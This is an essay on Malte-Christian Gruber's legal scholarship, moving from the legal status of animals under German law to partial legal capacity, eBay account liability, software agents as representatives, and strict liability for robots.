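# Malte-Christian Gruber's "Rechtsschutz für nichtmenschliches Leben" and the legal status of machines

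## What the 2006 book argues about animals and nature

*Rechtsschutz für nichtmenschliches Leben* ("Legal protection for non-human life"), by the German legal scholar Malte-Christian Gruber, is about the moral status of living things and its implementation in animal protection, nature conservation and environmental law. A being has moral status if it counts morally for its own sake, not only because it is useful or dear to someone else. Gruber wrote the book as a doctoral thesis in law at Goethe University Frankfurt, dated 2005, and Nomos published it in 2006.

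Gruber completed his habilitation, the second thesis that qualifies German academics for a chair, in Frankfurt in 2013, and gave his inaugural lecture at the University of Giessen in January 2024. His list of publications (Gruber 2025) includes titles on animals, genetic resources, brain stimulation, robots and climate liability. From 2012 he cited the 2006 book in arguing that some software agents, programs that act for a user without instructions for each step, could in part be legal subjects. His earlier claims about animals therefore matter for his later claims about machines.

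The book has had little traceable reception. Stucki (2012), in *Rechtstheoretische Reflexionen zur Begründung eines tierlichen Rechtssubjekts*, an article on whether animals can be legal subjects, counted it among the few detailed legal treatments of animal rights and cited specific pages about thirty times. Gruber lists one review, two pages by Johannes Caspar in the journal *Natur und Recht* in 2007. Caspar had considered a third legal category for animals, between persons and things, in a 1999 book. The yearly literature survey in ALTEX, a journal on alternatives to animal experiments, did not cover Gruber's book. In that survey, *Mensch und Mitgeschöpf unter ethischen Aspekt*, the working group AG Literaturbericht (2006) reviewed a different Nomos title from that year, on animal protection as a human right. Gruber returned to the theme in 2007 in an eleven-page article, "Die Rechte des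 Lebendigen" ("The rights of the living"), in the Swiss journal *Aktuelle Juristische Praxis*. A collection on power, law and nature reprinted it in 2010.

### Persons, things and animals in German law

The two basic categories of German private law are persons, who hold rights and duties, and things, which persons have rights over. Every human is a person from birth, while companies, registered associations and foundations are persons because the law makes them so. Lawyers call the ability to hold rights and duties legal capacity (*Rechtsfähigkeit*), and whoever has it is a legal subject.

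Until 1990 German law classed animals as things, like furniture. The legislature then added § 90a to the Civil Code, which says that animals are not things and that special statutes protect them, but that the rules on things apply to them accordingly unless a statute provides otherwise. People therefore still own, sell and inherit dogs. Owners must now observe animal protection law, and someone who injures a dog may have to pay a vet's bill well above the dog's market price, but the change did not make animals legal persons. Switzerland made nearly the same change in 2003, and Stucki remarks drily that the law, which used to treat animals as things, now treats them like things.

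Since 1994, Article 20a of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, has obliged the state to protect the natural foundations of life, and in August 2002 parliament added the words "und die Tiere" ("and the animals"). Jörg Luy, one of the reviewers in *Mensch und Mitgeschöpf unter ethischen Aspekt*, remarks that the wording is by no means self-explanatory. It sets a state objective, which binds the legislature, authorities and courts but gives nobody a personal claim. Animal experiments best show how it can protect animals without giving them constitutional rights. The constitution sets no express limit on the basic right to freedom of science, and Martin Fielenbach, whose 2004 thesis Luy was reviewing, concluded that the amendment had been urgently necessary to let authorities refuse permission for ethically indefensible experiments. The Hessian Administrative Court reasoned similarly in June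 2004.

Protection, rights and standing are easily confused in this debate. Legal protection safeguards a being's interests or integrity, and a statute can provide it simply by forbidding people certain acts. If the being also has a right, the protection is owed to the being itself, and a breach wrongs it. Standing is the ability to bring a claim before a court, in person or through a representative. A baby has rights and can sue through its parents, whereas a laying hen has only protection.

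A 1988 case over North Sea seals tested these distinctions. A virus was killing the seals by the thousand, and environmental associations suspected that pollution had weakened them. The associations sued in the seals' name in the Administrative Court in Hamburg, challenging federal permits for dumping and burning waste at sea. The court did not decide whether the permits were lawful. It held that only humans, legal persons and certain associations and authorities could be parties to such a case, and that civil law treated animals as things. The associations could hardly have sued in their own name, since German administrative courts generally hear only those who assert a violation of their own rights. The seals thus had some legal protection but nobody who could go to court to enforce it. § 90a followed two years later, but it would not have rescued the case, because it stopped classing animals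 as things without making them legal persons.

### From moral status to legal personhood

Gruber starts from this unsettled position. Stucki quotes him as calling the animal in present law a thing of its own kind "mit gewissen Schutzbedürfnissen" (with certain needs for protection), and cites him for the view that breaking up the rigid division between person and thing has made room for a special status. Her article is mainly about Swiss law, though she holds that legal orders hardly differ on the basic position of animals. It is also a secondary source for the book. She quotes the book twice and reports Gruber's opinion in several places, but elsewhere she cites a page to support a statement of her own, which is weaker evidence of what Gruber wrote there. Still, she cites the book often enough that an argument can be reconstructed.

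The book's argument begins with the word "person", which has two uses. Used descriptively, it refers to beings with certain, mostly mental, properties: self-consciousness, autonomy, sentience, and a relation to their own past and future. Used normatively, it only prescribes that others treat a being as an end in itself whose interests morality or law protects. People conflate the two uses because most of the persons they know are persons in both senses.

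The properties on the descriptive list are not unique to humans. According to Stucki, Gruber (p. 97) treats the difference between humans and other animals as one of degree. Small children, people with severe mental disabilities and people in a coma lack some or all of these properties, but the law still makes them persons, even where they do not meet the definition. Gruber calls this *Gattungssolidarität*, solidarity with one's own species. For doubtful cases he has the maxim *in dubio pro persona*, "when in doubt, for the person", which echoes the criminal law rule that doubt favours the accused.

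Stucki draws a sharp conclusion from this. If the law does not ask a human for reason before granting legal capacity, it cannot hold the lack of reason against a chimpanzee. I̶t̶ 

would otherwise apply one test inside the species and another outside it. The inference is good against anyone who rests human rights on reason alone. It is less good against someone who takes solidarity with one's own kind as the reason itself, and who sees no inconsistency in favouring humans because they are human. Stucki answers that mere membership of a species is morally irrelevant. Gruber's own term leaves more room for the other view, because solidarity among humans neither rules out regard for animals nor requires it.

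Gruber therefore bases the positive case for animals on their interests. He treats the capacity to have interests as a necessary minimum condition for holding rights (p. 174). Purely bodily interests, such as being free of pain, deserve protection as much as refined ones. Stucki adds, again citing the book, that having interests requires at least a rudimentary consciousness, because a being must be able to experience something as good or bad. Many animals meet this condition, but a plant or a river would not, so protecting one would require something other than rights of this kind.

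Gruber then moves from morals to law in a sentence on page 161, which Stucki quotes. Whoever is morally a person, and so has inherent value, must "demnach auch juristisch" (accordingly in law as well) be treated as a person with a right of their own. On this view, a legislature that makes animals legal subjects is recognising a position they already have. By contrast, the law makes a company a person for convenience and could stop doing so.

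That step is important but not obvious, since many moral claims never become legal ones, and a legislature may have good reasons to leave them alone. Thomas Benedikt Schmidt, who rejected legal subjectivity for animals in a 1996 book, also warned against the idea that the legal order may decide at will who its subjects are, because a state that can admit subjects at will can also expel them, as National Socialist law did. Stucki responds to this worry by distinguishing humans, whom every legal order must recognise, from animals, whom it may also recognise. Gruber makes a stronger claim than Stucki, that the law must recognise a being that is morally a person.

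An old objection to animal rights is that only those who can bear duties can have rights. It comes from the idea of law as a contract among members who bind one another. Gruber, as Stucki cites him, replies that infants have rights but no duties, so excluding animals on this ground would be a double standard. This seems to me the most secure part of the argument, because German and Swiss law already treat infants this way.

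Gruber argues that legal subjects need not all have the same rights. The extent of an animal's rights depends on its constitution and way of life, including whether it is domesticated (p. 162). For example, a chimpanzee could benefit from a right to bodily integrity but not from a right to vote. Gruber goes further with the idea that legal capacity itself comes in degrees, which he also applies to embryos. That idea needs separate discussion.

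Despite these broad premises, Gruber grounds animals' moral and legal personhood in their closeness to humans. Stucki concludes that only great apes and the more highly developed pets could then be legal subjects. Apes are close to humans by descent, and pets through taming and shared life. She finds this result questionable and morally offensive because it denies personhood to pigs, cows and chickens based on the purpose humans have assigned to them. Her own proposal would cover every animal whose existence humans substantially affect.

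Her criticism identifies a real gap. A pig feels pain and has interests, so it meets the minimum condition as well as a dog does, and closeness to humans must be a separate criterion. One way to connect the two is to read closeness as an extension of species solidarity. If humans without the usual properties are persons because they belong with us, a dog that lives in the family might belong with us too. Stucki does not report Gruber as arguing this. On this reading, personhood would depend partly on human attachment and not only on what the animal is like, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the law merely recognises a status that already exists.

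In Stucki's account, Gruber's argument would require animal protection law to make some animals holders of rights, while the others would still be protected by duties. Her article does not discuss his proposals for nature conservation or environmental law, so only the book itself can serve as evidence for them. She cites the page just before the book's bibliography once, again for a general claim. Gruber holds there that attributions of legal subjectivity need not and should not stop at the species boundary.

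### Would duties be enough?

Many lawyers accept that animals matter for their own sake but see no need to give them rights. Animal protection law already imposes duties on humans. On the prevailing view, animals benefit from these duties only by reflex, as Schmidt put it, the way a passer-by benefits from a speed limit. If the duties are too weak, the legislature can tighten them at any time, just as it can lower a speed limit that is too high.

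Stucki replies that the duties are weak because animals are objects. German law forbids inflicting pain, suffering or harm on an animal without a "reasonable ground", but she objects that almost any human purpose counts as one. As long as animals are property, she argues, their interests can hardly ever outweigh those of their owners. A right would at least require anyone who infringed it to justify doing so against a holder with equal standing when interests are weighed.

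Her footnotes contain evidence for the other side. In two 2009 decisions on animal experiments, the Swiss Federal Supreme Court held that the interests in research and animal protection rank equally, and that giving research automatic priority would be unconstitutional. No animal held a right in either case. Courts can evidently weigh interests fairly on the basis of duties alone, though two rulings on animal experiments are weak evidence of how they would treat slaughterhouses.

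The need for better enforcement is a second argument for giving animals rights. In *Mensch und Mitgeschöpf unter ethischen Aspekt*, Regina Binder notes that only state bodies can pursue breaches of animal protection law, and that enforcement remains poor. If animals had rights, a representative could also go to court for them. But Binder prefers the *Verbandsklage*, an action that lets recognised associations sue even when none of their own rights are at stake. It would have solved the standing problem in the 1988 seal case without making seals legal persons.

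The objection holds up fairly well on results, as Stucki concedes. She thought it too early to tell whether rights would protect animals better or merely reach the same goal in a different way. Her later book *Grundrechte für Tiere* (2016) develops the model of animals as holders of fundamental rights. Schmitz-Lämmle's *Individualtierschutz in Recht und Grundgesetz* (2022), a Bremen thesis with Gruber as second examiner, returns to the possible advantages, including the doctrinal strength of individual rights. Gruber's sentence on page 161 does not depend on whether rights protect animals better. If an ape is morally a person, a law that protects it perfectly as an object still gives it the wrong status. This will not persuade someone who thinks legal status is only a tool for producing good outcomes.

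### German law in the mid-2020s

German statute law still protects animals and nature without making either a legal subject, and § 90a and Article 20a remain the governing provisions. In 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear a complaint that PETA had filed in the name of male piglets against castration without anaesthetic. Federal law has let associations sue over nature conservation since 2002, and several federal states, beginning with Bremen in 2007, have allowed similar suits over animal protection. The Regional Court of Erfurt departed furthest from this approach in two 2024 judgments on diesel cars with manipulated emissions. It derived rights of nature from the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union and used them as additional support for the buyers' claims for damages. Nature was not a party, and a regional court's reasoning does not bind other courts.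 Spain made the Mar Menor lagoon a legal person by statute in 2022, and its Constitutional Court upheld the law in November 2024.

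## Legal capacity as something attributed in degrees

Gruber (2014), in *Legal Subjects and Partial Legal Subjects in Electronic Commerce*, treats legal capacity as a collection of abilities that the law can grant one at a time and to different extents, whereas lawyers usually treat it as something a being either has or lacks. The essay first came out in German in 2012. Despite the title, its opening part deals with a definition from 1909, unborn children and business partnerships, and has little to do with computers. It connects the animals of the 2006 book to the software of Gruber's later work.

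### Ehrlich's definition

Gruber begins with Eugen Ehrlich, an Austrian jurist and one of the founders of the sociology of law. Ehrlich used the term "living law" for the rules people actually follow, whether or not a statute contains them. In *Die Rechtsfähigkeit* (1909), he defined legal capacity as the ability to enter into relations that existing law guarantees, and the resulting opportunity to enjoy "legally protected advantage". He thought this definition vague and nearly empty, but doubted that a short definition could be much better. In his view, legal capacity, like property or the family, had developed over a thousand years and still showed traces of every intermediate stage.

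Gruber takes two elements from this definition, participation in legal relations (such as buying, inheriting or owing money) and legal protection. An adult human has both, but an entity can have one without the other. For example, the law can protect a hen that buys and owes nothing, and a company that exists only to hold a patent can sue and pay tax although it has no welfare to protect.

Gruber thinks something counts as a participant if others treat it as one. He is more hesitant about protection, which in its strong form includes respect for dignity and what Hannah Arendt called the right to have rights. He writes that one would like to think only humans, or at least living beings, qualify for this. But he holds that both elements vary by degree in content and scope.

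### Persons by attribution

The nineteenth-century jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny held that every legal relation connects one person with another, so only persons can take part in one. Gruber takes his account of persons from Kant, who in 1797 defined a person as a subject to whom one can impute actions. To impute, or attribute, an action to someone is to treat the act and its effects as that person's own. For example, people hold a roofer responsible for throwing a tile that hits a passer-by, but they look only for a cause if a storm blew the tile off the roof.

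On Gruber's reading, an action counts as someone's own only if other people attribute it to them. Reason or the ability to move is not enough by itself. Personhood is then a role in social and legal dealings, and it need not be limited to human individuals. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, offers a working definition of a legal subject that compares the status to an avatar through which a human or other entity takes part in law. The law in force determines who gets one.

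Older German law was more explicit that legal capacity is attributed. In *Warum Nicht-Menschenrechte?*, Gruber (2016) quotes the Prussian code of 1794, which called a human being a person insofar as he enjoyed certain rights in civil society. Under § 1 of today's Civil Code, legal capacity begins with the completion of birth. A legislature chose this moment over others, such as conception, even though the rule sounds like a fact of nature.

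Kant's view fits this argument awkwardly. In the passage Gruber quotes in a footnote, Kant ties imputation to freedom of choice. He goes on to define a thing as something to which nothing can be imputed, and he would have counted a software agent as a thing. Gruber concedes that Kant meant only accountable human beings. To extend the idea beyond them, Gruber cites Thomas Raiser, Gunther Teubner (a Frankfurt lawyer and legal sociologist), and his own 2009 essay in a volume honouring Teubner, but he does not cite the 2006 book at this point.

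In the book, by contrast, the law recognises a status that an animal already has. On the later account, nobody is a legal subject until others treat them as one. The two views are compatible if recognition governs protection and attribution governs participation, and Gruber's hesitation about protection suggests a division of this kind. But then the book's argument about what animals deserve is little help in deciding who or what may conclude a contract.

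### Unborn children and partnerships

Gruber's first example of partial legal capacity is the unborn child. Under § 1923 of the Civil Code, only someone alive at the time of a death can inherit, but the second paragraph treats a child already conceived by then as born before the death. If a man dies while his wife is five months pregnant, the child inherits alongside its siblings. The general rule on damages for injury, § 823(1), also covers harm before birth, so a child born with injuries from a car accident during the pregnancy can claim against the driver. Gruber concludes that the unborn child has partial legal capacity from conception.

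Because the child "counts as" born under § 1923 and the claims depend on a live birth, one could instead say that the law gives a born person certain rights with effect from an earlier date, and that the embryo holds nothing in the meantime. The practical results are much the same, but on this reading the law backdates full capacity and recognises no lesser degree of it.

For the unborn child, Gruber relies on an essay he wrote in 2003, not on the 2006 book. The title he gives for it concerns arguments from potentiality and their relevance to the legal status of "biofacts". Such arguments hold that an embryo deserves protection for what it can become, and "biofacts", from "bio" and "artefact", are living things that technology has helped to produce. The essay appeared in a volume subtitled "an essay on the human being between artefact and living being". So Gruber was working on the border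 between made and living things before he finished his thesis, and that subject is closer to the later question about machines than animal protection is.

Gruber adds that doubts about brain death and about patients in a persistent vegetative state are leading to more of these partial attributions of personality. This describes the philosophical debate better than it describes German statute law. Under that law, a patient in a vegetative state keeps full legal capacity and someone else acts for them, just as a two-year-old can own a house but cannot sell it.

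Partnerships are better evidence. A civil law partnership is a group of people who pursue a common purpose under a contract, such as two building firms that put up a bridge together. On the traditional view, only the partners had rights and debts, although suppliers and banks had long dealt with the partnership under its own name. In June 2000 the legislature added § 14(2) to the Civil Code, which defines a partnership with legal capacity as one that can acquire rights and incur liabilities. In 2001 the Federal Court of Justice held that a civil law partnership has legal capacity insofar as it takes on its own rights and duties in dealings with outsiders. Gruber quotes the ruling's phrase "limited legal subjectivity". In 2005 the court found that the owners of flats in one building form an association with partial legal capacity, so the association itself can order heating oil and owe the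 price. Gruber sees these changes as an example of Ehrlich's living law, since the legislature and courts followed business practice.

Since January 2024 the Civil Code itself has given legal capacity to civil law partnerships whose members intend them to take part in legal dealings (§ 705). This supports Gruber's view that law follows practice, but it also suggests that partial capacity was a temporary stage in the development of a more ordinary legal status. Ehrlich's intermediate stages also follow one another in time. Gruber uses the term for degrees that exist at the same time as well. Ehrlich gives this use some support, since he described how the political, family, property and personal rights of human beings varied. Still, the fact that legal capacity developed in stages does not mean that the earlier stages remain available as lesser degrees of capacity for new kinds of being.

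### What Gruber cites the 2006 book for

Gruber cites a 2013 essay on human dignity for the claim that participation and protection both come in degrees, and adds a "see also" to pages 160 and following of the 2006 book. Citations by two other authors suggest what those pages cover. Stucki cites pages 161 and 162 on legal personhood and the extent of an animal's rights. Teubner (2007), in *Rights of Non-humans?*, cites pages 160 and following for the view that constitutional protection of animals is a legal consequence of important cultural and political changes.

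All of this concerns animals. It supports the idea that protection can vary in scope from one being to another, so Gruber's citation is fair to that extent. Neither author cites these pages on participation in legal dealings or on artefacts. The opening part of the 2014 essay mentions the book only once more, next to Teubner's article, as a general reference on the rights of non-human organisms and other entities.

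### Teubner on rats and computers

Teubner's text is the lecture version of an article that appeared in December 2006, the same year as Gruber's book. It opens with a 1522 trial in Autun, in Burgundy, where an ecclesiastical court summoned the rats of the diocese for eating the barley crop and appointed a lawyer to defend them. The court could not settle how long the rats should have to appear, so it adjourned indefinitely and the rats won by default. There are more than two hundred well-recorded animal trials from Western Europe between the ninth and nineteenth centuries. Teubner concludes that the number of non-human actors in law varies with how a society is organised, not with scientific progress.

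Teubner then argues that societies treat non-humans as persons because it helps people cope with uncertainty. Suppose a trader has to buy from a program that sets its own prices. The trader does not know how it works, and so treats it as a black box and watches how it reacts to offers. The trader also assumes that the program makes choices, and that its choices and the trader's depend on each other, which sociologists call double contingency. Finally, the trader treats the program as something one can address and expect an answer from. None of this has to be true of the program's inner workings. It lets the trader consider how the program will respond to the next offer without knowing what causes the prices. Teubner's own example is a game of chess against the computer Deep Blue.

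Teubner suspects that the method allows successful interaction only with adaptable software agents and domesticated animals. The French sociologist Bruno Latour, on whom he draws, was willing to treat all kinds of natural objects as actors. In a footnote, Teubner refers to Gruber's book for "a similar distinction" but does not explain the similarity. He may have had in mind the book's preference for animals that are close to humans, which according to Stucki favours pets. The two men were reading each other's work, since Teubner thanks Gruber for comments and Gruber thanks Teubner in the 2014 essay.

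Teubner also treats legal capacity as a matter of degree. The law can distinguish between mere interests, partial rights and full rights, or between limited and full capacity to act, and it can confine a status to one area of life. Labour unions at the start of the twentieth century, for example, were powerful in politics but were not legal persons. Gruber's 2016 essay combines this with Ehrlich's view, adopting the point about uncertainty and arguing that legal capacity can range from a single ability, such as owning assets, to the full status of a person.

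Teubner warns, however, that the same legal technique has opposite purposes for animals and electronic agents. Rights for animals protect them against human society. Electronic agents with legal status would be new centres of economic action, and society would have to defend itself against them. Gruber's case for animal rights therefore does not by itself justify giving software legal powers.

### From degrees to machines

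The idea of degrees answers well the common objection that programs cannot be actors in law because they have no legal capacity. If legislatures and courts attribute legal capacity, the fact that programs lack it now doesn't settle whether they should be given some of it later. A program could also hold one legal power without the rest, so it doesn't matter that it could not sensibly marry or vote. Schirmer (2019), in *Teilrechtsfähigkeit for Autonomous Systems*, proposes partial legal capacity as a "halfway" status for such systems. Mocanu (2022), in *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems*, examines that proposal through the "bundle theory", which takes legal personhood to be a cluster of separate entitlements and burdens. The bundle theory fits the German examples better than the idea of a halfway status does, because a partnership holds in full some of the legal positions that a human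 being holds.

All this shows only that the law could give machines some capacity. It could also give a parking meter some capacity, but has no reason to. A reason must come from elsewhere, and the uncertainty Teubner describes is not enough on its own. Dogs are unpredictable too, and German law deals with this without making them persons, by holding the keeper of a pet liable for the damage it does, without proof of fault (§ 833). Teubner himself calls personification one strategy among many.

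Another objection is that every stage on Gruber's list serves human beings. An unborn child is expected to be born as one, and a partnership consists of people doing business together, so the list might not extend beyond humans and groups of humans. This is a weak objection to giving software limited powers, since those powers would also serve people, both the users and their contracting partners. A foundation has no members, and the law makes it a person because people care about its purpose. The objection is much stronger against protecting a machine for its own sake. Of Gruber's examples, only the unborn child is protected in that way, and it is protected as a human being.

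A narrower difference, and one that is harder to dismiss, is that humans act for everyone and everything on the list (parents for the unborn child, partners for the partnership, a board for the foundation), whereas a software agent would itself act on behalf of a human. The existing stages show that the law can give rights to something that cannot act alone, but they offer no precedent for a non-human whose own choices bind other people. Animals do not provide one either, because an ape with a right to bodily integrity would still need someone to go to court for it. For this part of the case, Gruber relies far more on Teubner than on Ehrlich or the 2006 book.

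In *Warum Rechte?*, a reply to Gruber's 2016 essay, the philosopher Christoph Menke (2016) doubts that there is a continuous series at all. He argues that holders of rights have so far been able to demand them as well as receive them, as workers and women did. Animals and artefacts, in his view, can only receive rights, so including them changes the concept of a right. This is doubtful as an account of private law, since infants own property but demand nothing. It also fits software oddly, because a program, unlike an ape, can already fill in a claim form. Forster and Rieder (2021), in *Roboter als Rechtssubjekte*, also see a paradigm shift, and object that an electronic person would blur the boundary between humans and machines. That objection is stronger against a general status for machines than against a single, narrow power.

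Grading people's legal capacity has also done harm. In 1935 the jurist Karl Larenz argued that only people of "German blood" could be full members of the legal community. § 1 of the Civil Code excludes such rankings by giving every human being the same legal capacity from birth. Giving software a limited power would not change that rule, but anyone who says that legal capacity is always a matter of degree must explain why born humans are an exception. Teubner's later proposal, in *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?* (2018), avoids this general claim. He rejects full legal personification for software agents and argues for a status that fits each type of algorithm's role and the risk it creates.

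## Software agents as parts of a person or as partial legal subjects

Gruber's essay on electronic commerce describes two ways the law can include technology among legal subjects. A password-protected account can become part of its holder, so that the law treats the human and the account together as one bearer of responsibility, called an extended legal subject. A program that finds sellers and places orders by itself is too independent for that, so Gruber would make it a partial legal subject that represents its user, much as a shop assistant represents the shop's owner.

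### The necklace on eBay

The concept of the extended legal subject comes from a German judgment about a necklace. A woman offered it through her husband's eBay account at a minimum bid of 30 euros and described it as "Cartier style". She misspelled the German word *Halsband* as "Halzband", and lawyers still call the case by that name. Her husband had kept his login data in a desk that she could also use, and he faced claims under intellectual property and unfair competition law.

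In 2009 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, held that an account holder who fails to keep his login data safe must be treated as if he had acted himself when someone else uses the account. The court reasoned that an eBay account identifies its holder far more firmly than a letterhead or a name, which anyone can imitate. If someone else uses it, other traders may not know whom they are dealing with or whom to sue.

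Courts had usually held people in the husband's position liable under *Störerhaftung*, the liability of someone who contributes to an infringement without committing it. It leads to an order to stop and applies only if the person neglected a reasonable duty to check. In "Halzband", the court went further and held the husband liable as the perpetrator.

Gruber finds the court's reasoning weak. When the husband left his password in the desk, nobody's trade mark was in danger yet, so it is hard to say he was careless towards a trade mark owner. The court pointed to confusion about who was trading, but its rule applies even where everyone knows who is trading, and people could easily open eBay accounts under false names anyway. Gruber thinks the statutes that make business owners liable for infringements by their staff offer a better model, because they stop owners from profiting from the division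 of labour and then blaming an employee. But those statutes only cover acts connected with the business.

On Gruber's reading, the husband is liable because somebody acted in a technical area that belongs to his identity. Other traders treat the account and its holder as one, so the law does too. The account has become a non-human part of the person, and it matters little, except for damages, whether the husband, his wife or a child was at the keyboard.

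The "Halzband" judgment can be explained without the idea of an extended subject. The husband had a duty to protect his login data and broke it, which is a familiar reason for liability. The two explanations lead to different results if a hacker breaks into a well-guarded account. Under the court's rule, the holder would not be liable, whereas Gruber wants attribution that does not depend on judges finding a new breach of duty in every case. In return, people would know in advance what they are liable for and could buy insurance or set money aside. Gruber concedes that the courts do not speak of extended subjects. He also limits the idea to cases where human and technical responsibility are inseparable, and doubts that "Halzband" was one of them.

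Later rulings limited the scope of the case. In 2010 the court refused to apply it to copyright infringement over a private Wi-Fi connection, because an internet address does not identify a person in the way an eBay account does. In 2011 the court refused to extend the case to contracts. A bidder had sued a woman over restaurant equipment offered through her eBay account, and she said that her husband had listed it without her knowledge. The court held that storing a password carelessly does not by itself bind the account holder to a contract. It applied the rules on representation by analogy, so she would have been bound only if she had authorised the offer, approved it later, or let the bidder believe that she had agreed to it.

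Gruber complains that these distinctions bring back the case-by-case weighing he wanted to avoid. They also leave few cases for the extended legal subject, because software agents mostly make contracts, and the court had already turned to representation for those.

### Software as a representative

A software agent compares offers and sends orders without waiting for its user, whereas an eBay account does nothing until someone logs in. Gruber thinks the agent's independence keeps disrupting its link to the user, which he calls a loose association at best. He also thinks that extending the user's responsibility to everything the agent does would eventually ask too much of a human being. He therefore looks to the legal rules for people who act on behalf of others.

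Under §§ 164 and following of the Civil Code, a representative who makes an authorized declaration in someone else's name binds that person directly. When a shop assistant sells a coat, the contract is between the customer and the shop's owner. Gruber would apply these rules to software by analogy. At first, the program would have only the legal capacity to make binding declarations for its user. If that proved too little, the law could require insurance or let the program own assets that creditors could claim.

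The standard objection to treating software agents as representatives is that only a legal subject can be a representative, and a program is not one. Gruber again answers that legal capacity comes in degrees. The Civil Code also requires little of representatives. Under § 165, a fourteen-year-old can buy a car for her mother, although she could not buy one for herself without her parents' consent. She needs no protection in this case because the contract binds her mother.

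But the girl is still a person, whereas a legislature, or perhaps the courts, would first have to give a program this ability.

A related objection, which is harder to answer, is that a representative must make her own declaration rather than deliver someone else's, as a messenger does. In a 2012 case about an online flight booking, the Federal Court of Justice held that the person who uses a computer system makes the declaration, not the system. Gruber could reply that German law no longer requires a conscious decision even from humans. In the textbook example, a visitor to a wine auction waves to a friend and thereby buys a barrel, because he should have realised that the auctioneer would take the wave as a bid. If a human can make a binding declaration without meaning to, it seems odd to require a conscious decision from a program.

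This reply also supports the opposing view. If the law can bind people to declarations they never meant to make, it can bind a user directly to a program's order, so no representative is needed.

### Who pays for an unforeseen order?

An invented case illustrates the difference. A café owner tells a purchasing program to keep her stocked with coffee. She uses about 50 kilograms a month. The program finds reports of a failed harvest and orders 2,000 kilograms from a wholesaler for 30,000 euros. She did not foresee the order and does not want the coffee.

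Under ordinary attribution the program is a tool, so the order is hers and she owes the 30,000 euros. She could try to rescind the contract for mistake (§ 119), but a wrong forecast is usually only a mistaken motive, which is not a ground for rescission. Her chances would be better if the software had garbled a number she typed in. Even then she would have to compensate the wholesaler for losses it suffered by relying on the order (§ 122).

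If the program were part of an extended legal subject, she would owe the same amount, because the order came from a technical area assigned to her. Her intentions and any carelessness would not matter. Her only advantage would be that she knew this beforehand and could insure herself.

If the program is treated as her representative, the result depends on its authority. If she told it to keep the café stocked and set no limit, the order probably falls within that authority, and she pays again. If she had capped each order at 5,000 euros, the contract would not bind her unless she approved it (§ 177) or had led the wholesaler to believe that the program could order without limit. Otherwise, the wholesaler would have to claim against the program as her representative. Under § 179, a human who acts without authority must perform the contract or pay damages, but owes only the reliance losses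 if they did not know they lacked authority. A program has no money of its own, so an insurer or a fund set up for the program would have to cover the loss, or the wholesaler would bear it.

Assets and insurance matter so much to Gruber's proposal because, without them, representation protects the user at the expense of whoever dealt with the program. The proposal also changes less than it first appears to, since the user escapes liability only if she has set a limit.

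A legislature could protect her without making the program a legal subject at all. The United Nations Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in 2024, attributes a system's actions to the person who uses it. But the other party may not rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known this. This rule might well prevent the café's regular wholesaler from relying on an order for forty times the usual amount.

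### Robots that injure people

Representation does not help when a delivery robot knocks down a cyclist, because no one has made a declaration or concluded a contract. Gruber's 2013 article *Gefährdungshaftung für informationstechnologische Risiken* proposed strict liability for such accidents, which is liability for harm from a permitted but dangerous activity, without proof of fault.

His model is railway liability. Nineteenth-century law generally made people pay only for harm they had caused through their own fault, and often nobody was at fault for a railway accident. Passengers and workers then bore their own losses while the operators kept the profits. Legislatures eventually made the operators pay regardless of fault, but capped the sums and limited the kinds of damage covered, which made the risk easier to insure. In their conference slides *Zumutung und Zumutbarkeit von Verantwortung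 in Mensch-Maschine-Assoziationen*, Gruber and Ziemann (2012) described the liability of animal keepers as a "pre-modern" form of this kind of liability.

Gruber expected ordinary product liability to fail many victims. A manufacturer pays for defects, but it may be impossible to find the defect in a machine built to adapt to its surroundings and exchange data with other machines. The manufacturer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect when the product came onto the market. Gruber feared that courts would then invent more and more duties of supervision for operators, who could not fulfil them because they do not control the machine. He saw this already happening in cases like "Halzband" and called it "crypto" strict liability, meaning liability without real fault that courts still describe as carelessness.

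Gruber's draft clause makes the manufacturer and the operator jointly liable whenever the operation of a robot kills or injures someone or damages property. The victim can claim the whole loss from either, and the two then divide it in shares fixed beforehand. A manufacturer that proves the robot had no defect can recover more from the operator, but it always bears a minimum share of the risk that a defect was undiscoverable. Gruber wanted separate rules for household, traffic, care and surgical robots because the risks and the people who benefit differ by field.

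Gruber does not reject robot personhood. Near the end of the article, he calls it an idea that is perhaps still somewhat bold but lies on the same line of development. A robot could own assets to pay damages without having basic rights, and everyone would know in advance who pays and up to what amount, just as under strict liability. But the article includes a draft clause only for strict liability. It also contains a good reason to prefer strict liability, although Gruber does not use it against personhood. He describes robots as parts of networks in which nobody may be able to tell which device caused the harm. Giving a robot its own fund is useful only if people can tell that that robot caused the harm. The manufacturer or the operator would also most likely have to fill the fund, and strict liability reaches both of them directly.

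*Außervertragliche Haftung für fremde Autonomie* (Mayrhofer 2023), a Munich thesis on non-contractual liability, compares harm done by human helpers, animals and machines. Employers are liable for their own carelessness in choosing and supervising staff, which the law presumes unless they disprove it. Pet owners are strictly liable, while farmers can avoid liability for working animals by proving that they took enough care. For machines, she argues that the manufacturer should be primarily liable, because it profits from the risk and has the most influence over it.

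She opposes blanket strict liability for autonomous technology, because autonomy makes a machine hard to control but not necessarily very dangerous. She would keep liability for defects and add strict liability for especially dangerous products. Gruber's joint liability would cover every robot in a regulated field, including harmless ones.

One of Mayrhofer's examples is a program that correctly detects a tumour in 92.4 per cent of cases. It may do better than doctors overall, but it may still miss tumours that a doctor would have found. If hospitals had to compensate every such patient, they would have a reason to avoid the safer method. Mayrhofer therefore treats this remaining loss as part of the general risk of life, with public funds for cases of hardship. That is hard on a patient who could have claimed compensation if a careless doctor had made the same mistake. But she is right that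 a rule based only on the harm a new technology does to its victims fails to account for the people it saves.

Mayrhofer also identifies a different helper. In her view, a program cannot be one because it has no legal capacity, but its manufacturer can. She would make businesses that use autonomous machines guarantors for a victim's claims against the manufacturer. They could usually avoid liability by showing that they had taken reasonable steps to keep those claims enforceable. The victim would often have a second solvent debtor without the law having to create a new kind of person.

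### Attribution without personhood

In 2025 Gruber and his doctoral student Jann Maatz published "Nichtmenschliche Zurechnungssubjekte" ("Nonhuman subjects of attribution"), an article on private-law responsibility. Their entries on the electronic person in a 2026 commentary on artificial intelligence cover legal subjectivity and partial legal capacity separately. "Subject of attribution" can mean less than "legal subject", because the law can attribute an act to something without giving it rights or property.

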